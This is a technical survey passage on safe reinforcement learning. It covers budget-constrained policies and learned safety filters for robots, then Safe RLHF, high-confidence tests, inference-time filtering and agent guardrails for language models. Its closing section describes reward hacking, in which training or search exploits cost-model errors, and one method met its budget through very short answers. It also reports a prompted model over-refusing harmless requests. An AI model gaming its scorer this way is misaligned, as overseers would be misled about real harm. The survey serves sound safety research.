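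An ordinary constrained policy has its budget built into its parameters, so a new budget requires more training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving the policy the budget $d$ as an extra input. Their method, CCPO, collects data at only a few budgets and has two parts. The first splits each critic into features of the state and action, and weights that depend only on the budget:

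$$Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(d).$$

The critics can then estimate return and cost at budgets that never occurred in the data. The second part uses these estimates to compute a target distribution over actions for each budget,

$$q(a\mid s,d) \propto \pi(a\mid s,d)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a\mid d)-\lambda_d\,Q_C(s,a\mid d)}{\eta_d}\right),$$

and trains the policy to imitate it. The multiplier $\lambda_d$ enforces the budget, and $\eta_d$ limits how far the target moves from the present policy.

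Yao and colleagues collected data for CCPO at cost budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policy at thirteen budgets from 10 to 70. Its average cost above the budget was between 0.2 and 3.1 across five simulated driving, flying and running tasks. A Lagrangian version of SAC that was simply given the budget as an input exceeded it by 5.3 to 13.2. Blending the actions of separately trained policies did better than CCPO on one task, a simulated four-legged robot, where the excess was 0.2 against CCPO's 3.1 and the reward was only slightly lower.

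They also derive a bound on the excess at budgets not used in training, which shrinks as the number of training budgets grows. The bound assumes that the critics split exactly as above and that $z(d)$ is close to a polynomial, and a designer cannot easily verify either assumption for a neural network. CCPO changes the robot's plans as well as its limit, so a looser budget can lead the robot to cross the bridge more often. Like any constrained policy, however, it has no component that blocks an unusually risky crossing.

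### Protecting a policy that trained without the critic

Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, and their designers may want to add a filter without retraining them. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EigenSafe* on a robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything.

Their critic addresses a problem with undiscounted failure probability. If every step carries some risk, a robot that runs for ever will eventually fail, so every action has a failure probability of 1 and the critic cannot rank them. Jang and colleagues instead use the rate at which survival declines. Under fairly general conditions, over a long horizon of $t$ steps,

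$$\Pr[\text{no failure in } t \text{ steps} \mid s,a] \approx c\,\psi(s,a)\,\rho^t,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\rho$ is the policy's long-run survival rate per step and $\psi(s,a)$ is the relative safety of the action. An action with $\psi = 0.8$ is about twice as likely as one with $\psi = 0.4$ to avoid failure for 200 steps, and also for 400. Training adjusts $\psi$ and $\rho$ until

$$\rho\,\psi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s',a')\big],$$

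with $\psi$ set to zero after a failure. An extra term keeps its largest value near 1, since $\psi = 0$ everywhere would also satisfy the equation.

The data consisted of 150 successful and 203 failed attempts under human control. At each step, the imitation policy proposed 50 actions, the critic ranked them by safety, and the robot arm carried out the $k$-th safest. With $k = 10$, the arm was safer and completed the task more often than without the filter. It also did better than a policy trained only on the successful attempts. Always choosing the top-ranked action ($k = 1$) did not bring the same improvement, because the critic often gives its highest safety scores to unfamiliar actions whose risk it underestimates.

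Each setting had only 20 trials. The critic and the policy learned from the same recordings, so the critic estimated risk under behaviour much like the policy's own. A policy from another source would be a harder test. This filter only ranks the proposals, so if all 50 are dangerous, the robot still carries out the tenth safest.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gives an idea of how much even a very good filter can add. Its filter uses an exact simulator to look ahead, and it protects robot policies that turn images and written instructions into actions. It raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one combination, the share rose from 40.4 to 63.4 per cent. Of the 500 episodes in that combination, the filter made 122 unsafe ones safe and 7 safe ones unsafe. More than a third were still unsafe, even though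 the simulator was exact.

Each intervention also changes where the robot goes next. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that overrides can lead an imitation policy into states its demonstrations never covered, and recommends collecting demonstrations closer to those states. Cao and Bansal likewise attribute unfinished episodes in their tests to the filter moving the arm to safe states from which the task policy had never learned to resume.

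### Changed dynamics and unfamiliar observations

Suppose the ice thickens and the risk of crossing the bridge rises from 0.04 to 0.12. A constrained policy that crosses on half of its trips now fails on 6 per cent of all trips, three times its budget, and nothing on the robot detects the change. A filter helps only if its critic gives the bridge a higher risk score. If the thicker ice looks the same to the camera, the score stays at 0.04.

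Even a filter that measures obstacles directly can protect a robot much less well on unfamiliar maps. Cinun and Hu tested their robot on three new simulated maps with the filter on. Collisions and falls ended 1.2 per cent of episodes on the map most like the training maps, 11.4 per cent on one with narrower passages and 38.6 per cent on the least similar one. SAC without a filter failed in 66 to 83 per cent of episodes.

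*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) notes that safety value functions struggle to adapt to changes after deployment, and several recent methods try to make filters do so. ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjusts its threshold to the critic's recent errors. It uses a reachability critic, for which higher values are safer. At each step:

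1. The robot acts and observes the next state. The Bellman equation then gives an updated value $R_t$ for the action just taken.
2. ACoFi records the shortfall $\max\{Q(s_t,a_t)-R_t,\,0\}$, the amount by which the critic was too optimistic.
3. It takes a high quantile $q$ of all shortfalls so far as a safety allowance.
4. It accepts the next task action only if $Q(s,a) - q \ge \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)g(s)$, where $g$ is the present margin and $\varepsilon$ the lowest acceptable value for the following state. Otherwise the recovery policy acts.

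ACoFi uses a target rate $\alpha$ to set the quantile. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it starts at the 80th percentile, raises the percentile by 4 points each time a shortfall exceeds the allowance, and otherwise lowers it by 1 point. These changes balance when the shortfall exceeds the allowance on one step in five. With these settings, and without assuming exchangeability, after $T$ steps the share of steps on which the shortfall exceeds the allowance differs from 0.2 by at most $17/T$, so it is at most 37 per cent after 100 steps and 21.7 per cent after 1,000.

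In one test, a simulated car with random changes to its speed drove for about 600 steps per run. Its value fell below the required level on 15.2 steps without a filter, 3.8 with a fixed threshold and 2.0 with ACoFi. On a harder driving task from Safety Gymnasium, this happened on 287 of every 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 to 54 with ACoFi, depending on $\alpha$. But both filters cut the number of goals the car reached per run by more than three quarters, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with a fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi.

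These counts come from the learned critic and do not measure actual collisions. The long-run bound has the same limitation, because it restricts how often the critic's estimate conflicts with its updated estimate and would hold even if both were wrong. ACoFi also does not certify that the recovery policy is safe.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, deal with unfamiliar situations before deployment. Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent of a world model and measures

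$$u = H(\text{average of the predictions}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. If all the networks predict that a block will land somewhere within the same 2 centimetres, $u$ is zero, because they agree about the randomness. If each confidently predicts a different place, $u$ is large. As in Dyna-SAuR, a high $u$ counts as a failure during the training of the critic and recovery policy. A conformal threshold on $u$ limits false alarms on familiar data, but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar situations.

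Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Same world model, ignoring uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, also counting ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

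Counting ordinary randomness as a hazard prevented few additional failures and left many more episodes unfinished. UNISafe also reduced failures on a physical robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower.

ACoFi and UNISafe can both miss a change in conditions. Cao and Bansal put a simulated car on a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training, and it crashed with each filter. ACoFi's shortfall stayed at zero for several steps because the critic and its updated estimate came from the same outdated world model. UNISafe's networks made similar predictions that were all wrong.

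Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the latent predicted by the world model with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. It considers a wider range of latents when recent errors are larger, and uses the lowest safety value in that range. On the slippery patch, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away. In a simulated arm task with altered timing or delayed images, this filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the arm stuck, repeatedly handing control to the recovery policy. On a physical arm with delayed images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's.

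Cao and Bansal trained the competing filters themselves, on a different world model from the one ACoFi originally used, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Their filter also reacts only after a prediction has been wrong, which is too late if the first mistake causes an accident.

### What to log in deployment

Operators can detect many of these problems by logging four quantities for each route and weather type. The interpretations below assume that the policy and threshold stay the same.

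| Quantity | What a rise suggests | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate: share of proposals refused | Harder conditions, or a critic that finds familiar actions unfamiliar | Easier conditions, or a critic that no longer recognises a hazard |
| Time under the recovery policy | Stalling, or a task policy that cannot resume after an intervention | Easier conditions, or missed hazards |
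| Near misses: times the measured margin drops below a set distance | False acceptances, or interventions that come too late | More room to react, or more caution |
| Critic error: difference between predictions and later observations | Changed dynamics, delayed sensors or a fault | A better match, or a check that shares the model's mistakes |

These measures are more informative together than separately. More refusals with a steady critic error suggest that the robot has met harder situations, which the critic still predicts well. If refusals and critic error both rise, the robot or its surroundings have probably changed, and the critic needs new data. Fewer refusals with more near misses is the most dangerous combination, because the filter is accepting actions it should refuse. If the refusal rate is steady but the recovery policy stays in control for longer, the operator should look for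 places where the robot shuttles back and forth.

The operator needs to check the critic for errors against outside observations, such as the next camera image or a measured distance. If the critic estimates undiscounted failure probability, the operator can also compare its scores with outcomes. Among 10,000 trips that start with a score of 0.01, about 100 should end in failure if the critic is accurate. Near misses give an earlier warning because they are more common than failures.

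The operator cannot identify false refusals from the logs alone, so they still have to replay a sample of refused actions in a simulator. A constrained policy has no refusals to log, but its critic can still score each action in the background. If those scores or the near misses start to rise, the operator can withdraw the robot before the failure count shows that it is over budget.

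## The same choice in language models: cost-constrained training and filtering of outputs

A language model is also a policy. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. An action can also be a whole reply or, for a model that works as an agent, a tool call such as placing an order. As with a robot, designers can train the model to keep its average harm within a budget, or check its actions before they take effect. Checking is easier for text in one respect, because the result of adding a token is fully predictable, so a filter can try out several continuations before the user sees any of them.

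### Learning a cost from human judgements

No sensor detects a harmful reply, so the cost has to come from people's judgements. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's preferences between replies. Crowdworkers first labelled each reply as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and for harm.

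The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the reply. The harm rankings and labels train a cost model $C(x,y)$. For a pair in which people judged $y_w$ more harmful than $y_l$, its loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful reply and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term trains the model to rank replies. It depends only on differences between costs, so costs of 3 and 1 fit a ranking as well as costs of −1 and −3. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the costs of harmful replies above 0 and those of safe replies below it. Without these terms, a budget on the average cost would have no definite meaning.

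The cost model scores the harm in a finished reply, so it resembles a graded failure indicator more than a safety critic. On test data from all rounds of the project, it matched the crowdworkers' safety labels for 86 per cent of replies and their harm rankings for 70 per cent of pairs.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, and repeated a cycle three times:

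1. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and crowdworkers label and rank them.
2. The rankings and labels train a reward model and a cost model.
3. PPO trains the language model to earn a high reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, where $\lambda$ is the usual Lagrange multiplier.
4. From the second round on, researchers look for prompts that still produce harmful replies and add them to the training prompts.

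Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most 0. This was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Costs can be negative, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. Nine replies with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 10 average −1.7, which satisfies the constraint for $d = 1$ although one reply in ten is harmful.

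After three rounds, the share of replies to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to beating the original model about 89 and 80 per cent of the time. The new prompts probably contributed to the improvement alongside the constraint. To isolate the multiplier's effect better, Dai and colleagues replaced it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in a separate comparison. Every fixed weight gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, according to GPT-4.

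### Testing the trained model

Safe RLHF does not check whether the finished model meets the limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a test in a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts, let the trained model answer them, and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

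$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ costs and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 90 per cent confidence, the average cost has to be about 0.1 below the limit. A stricter constraint during training makes it more likely that the model passes.

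In 30 runs with an allowed failure probability of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. GPT-4 also compared replies from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF on 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF on 46 and Safe RLHF on 29.

The guarantee covers the cost model's average output on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if users change how they phrase requests. They also trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the terms that fix the zero point, so a cost below 0 does not necessarily mean that a person would call the reply safe.

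Other successors change the constraint. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the share of replies above that level must not exceed a reference model's share, so very safe replies can no longer offset very harmful ones. SafeDPO removes the cost model. According to *BSO* (2026), it trains directly on pairs of replies and swaps the ranking when people preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. This is simpler, but the designer can no longer set a cost budget.

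### When the scorer is biased

The strongest recent evidence on constrained training comes from *Safety as a Budget* (Han, November 2026). Han trained a small model that answers questions about images, with a 10 per cent budget for harmful help and another 10 per cent budget for refusals of harmless requests. He used an existing language model to estimate the probability of each event from the reply, instead of training a cost model.

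The training algorithm was GRPO, which samples several replies to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Its standard version divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the multiplier. Suppose a reply with harm probability $p$ earns $1-(1+\lambda)p$, and two replies to a harmful prompt have harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.7 when $\lambda = 0$, and 0.5 and −0.5 when $\lambda = 4$. After the division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the policy update is the same. In Han's runs, the multiplier climbed above 3 without reducing harm. Scaling the reward and the penalty separately before combining them solves this problem.

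The other problem was bias. The scorer put the average refusal probability for harmless requests at 18 per cent, but the labelled rate was 2 per cent. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the harm budget. In general, if the scorer overestimates a rate by $b$ and the multiplier settles between its limits, the true rate ends at

$$h = \varepsilon - b,$$

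where $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Han corrected the scores with a map fitted to labelled replies from training. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to roughly 0.01.

| Training method | Harmful replies on 1,037 test prompts |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% |
| Budgets with uncorrected scores | 7.6% |
| Budgets with corrected scores | 4.8% |

These are averages over three training runs, and the last method had the lowest rate in each. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests gave a similar rate of 5.0 per cent, but the model then refused 25 per cent of harmless test requests, compared with 4 per cent after training with corrected scores.

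Han also distorted another scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each to the power 0.3 made them larger, and both multipliers rose to their maximum. Cubing them made them smaller, so the multipliers fell to zero and the model was no safer than one trained without a budget. A filter with a conformal threshold would have made the same decisions in all these cases, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

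This problem is more serious for language models than for robots because the multiplier responds to failures counted by the scorer itself, not to real failures as it can in robot training. The scorer's errors therefore go uncorrected unless people label a sample of replies.

### Scoring partial replies

A filter could wait for the whole reply and discard it if a classifier finds it harmful. To steer the model while it writes, the filter needs to know where a partial reply is heading. "The first step is to mix" may begin a cake recipe or instructions for a poison. A classifier of finished text has no reliable answer, whereas a critic estimates

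$$V(x,y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\,\big|\,y \text{ begins with } y_{1:t}\big],$$

the average cost of the finished reply if the model continues from its first $t$ tokens.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of scoring partial replies. The first used a scorer trained on complete replies. The second used a scorer trained on partial replies, each given the label of its complete reply. The third, CD-Q, trained a critic to predict the final score, and it performed best. However, when evaluated with separate reward and cost models, all three methods produced less helpful replies than the original model.

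Choosing among complete replies worked better. Their method, LARA, samples several replies and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is its reward and $c$ its cost. It calculates $\lambda$ beforehand from a small set of prompts, using an objective that also penalises KL divergence from the original model. For a given $\lambda$, the best policy is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

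where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty.

This penalty removes the delivery robot's difficulty at the icy bridge, where every mixture of the two routes was equally good at a multiplier of 100. If the original policy crosses half the time and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives crossing probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 at multipliers of 90, 100 and 110. Each multiplier gives one policy, and the expected cost never rises as the multiplier increases, so a binary search can find the multiplier that meets the budget.

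LARA therefore enforces an average budget at run time, without retraining. It always returns one of the sampled replies, even if all of them are harmful. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B, it produced more helpful replies than SafeDPO and was about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the model on the constraint, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods, so the extra training was worthwhile in this comparison.

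### A budget for each reply

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, limit the cost of every single reply. Their method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining safety budget $z$ to the state and updates it after each token:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

Costs cannot be negative here, so later safe text cannot make up for earlier harm. Without discounting, a reply that starts with a budget of 10 and incurs costs of 3 and 4 has 3 left. Once the budget is used up, the reply receives a very large penalty.

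A small critic uses the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished reply will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled replies per prompt. During generation, the method samples several blocks of tokens, gives the large penalty to any that the critic predicts will exceed the budget, and continues from the most promising ones. If it finds no safe block, it samples again and excludes tokens that failed at the same positions.

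InferenceGuard kept 91.04 per cent of Alpaca-7B's replies within the cost budget, and 100 per cent of those from Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. The filter therefore worked better on the policy that constrained training had already made safer. Competing methods that used a Lagrange multiplier often had a reasonable average cost, but some of their replies still exceeded the budget.

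"Almost surely safe" in the title refers to a theorem about the optimal policy when every violation is assigned an infinite cost. The theorem assumes that this policy exists and has a finite expected cost. It does not cover an imperfect critic or a search through a limited number of samples, which is why 9 per cent of Alpaca's replies could still exceed the budget.

### Replacing an agent's risky action

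Refusing a dangerous request is usually safe for a chatbot, but not for an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a guardrail called ReGuard that proposes a safer action. ReGuard is a small language model that learns the discounted reachability value used for robots, but takes a text description of the situation as input. The same network supplies both the safety critic and the recovery policy.

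In the main test, a language model drove a simulated car past obstacles by choosing to steer left, right or straight on. When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A controller given the exact positions succeeded in 85.2 per cent. ReGuard also raised the success rates of three driving models when it intervened only on actions it classified as unsafe.

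Pandya and colleagues compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a classifier that normally checks text for harmful content. They retrained Llama Guard to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate collision. The classifier stopped the car when it detected danger, so few runs ended in a crash, but no more runs reached the goal than without a guardrail. They also added a recovery policy, which had succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs when it controlled the car throughout. It hardly helped here because the classifier activated it too late, as a failure indicator would on the wet ramp.

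ReGuard has weaknesses too. It accepted 44 per cent of the actions from which its recovery policy then failed to save the car. In a shopping test, it kept seven of eight carts under a $50 limit. The model from which Pandya and colleagues had trained it kept five under the limit, but GPT-4o kept seven without special training. Eight carts are too few for a firm comparison. ReGuard also needs a simulator that shows the consequences of actions, and many software agents lack one.

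When designers can write the rules down, they don't need a learned critic. *MENTOR* (2026) checks tool calls against a formal specification, much like the original shields. For example, if an agent tries to pay before completing a required step, the shield can suggest the missing call. It can also repair an argument that breaks a rule, or change the token probabilities so that the agent cannot write an unsafe call. A separate language model translates the user's request and free-text tool outputs into events that the shield can check against the rules, so translation errors can still cause the shield to make mistakes.

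### Disputed labels and exploitable scores

People disagree about whether text is harmful, whereas they can easily tell whether a robot is in the river. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on safety 66.53 per cent of the time, and agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference instead of judging safety and helpfulness separately. Whether a model stays within its harm budget can also depend on the judge. In one of Han's runs with corrected scores, the budget was 10 per cent. A text-only judge labelled 7.1 per cent of the replies harmful, while a judge that also saw the images labelled 12.6 per cent harmful.

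The action space also makes filtering harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. A filter can score only a tiny sample of them, and there is no obvious way to move an unsafe reply to the nearest safe one, as a filter can with a steering command.

The most serious difference is that a search or training process can exploit the cost model's errors. If the cost model wrongly accepts 1 per cent of harmful replies and the language model generates only harmful ones, a filter that resamples until a reply passes has a 63 per cent chance of accepting a harmful reply within 100 independent draws. Training can do more damage because it makes the replies that the cost model wrongly accepts more common. Ji and colleagues observed a harmless version of this exploitation in a competing method, ARGS, which stayed within its safety budget largely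 by giving very short answers.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. *Suan* (2026) describes this as protection against reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores through errors in the scorer. In the formula for $\pi_\lambda$, a reply that was a million times rarer than another under the original model needs a net score about $14\beta$ higher to become equally likely. The penalty therefore limits exploitation of the scorer's errors on unusual replies but does little about errors on common ones.

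Retraining the cost model on the latest replies also helps, as in the three rounds of Safe RLHF. Even then, the designer needs a separate judge to tell whether harm has fallen or the model has only learned to get good scores from the cost model. In LARA's results, changing the multiplier clearly affected the balance of helpfulness and harm when reward and cost models judged the chosen replies, but hardly did so when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two qualities. Another possible explanation is that LARA had selected features that mainly affect the scores given by trained reward and cost models.

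The same caution applies to InferenceGuard's perfect result with Beaver-7B-v3. The cost model that defined its budget also measured its success, and it came from the Safe RLHF project, which had trained Beaver-7B-v3. If that project's cost models fail to detect the same kinds of harm, the training, the filter and the evaluation can all miss the same harmful replies. People would have to label a fresh sample of the filtered replies to find them.
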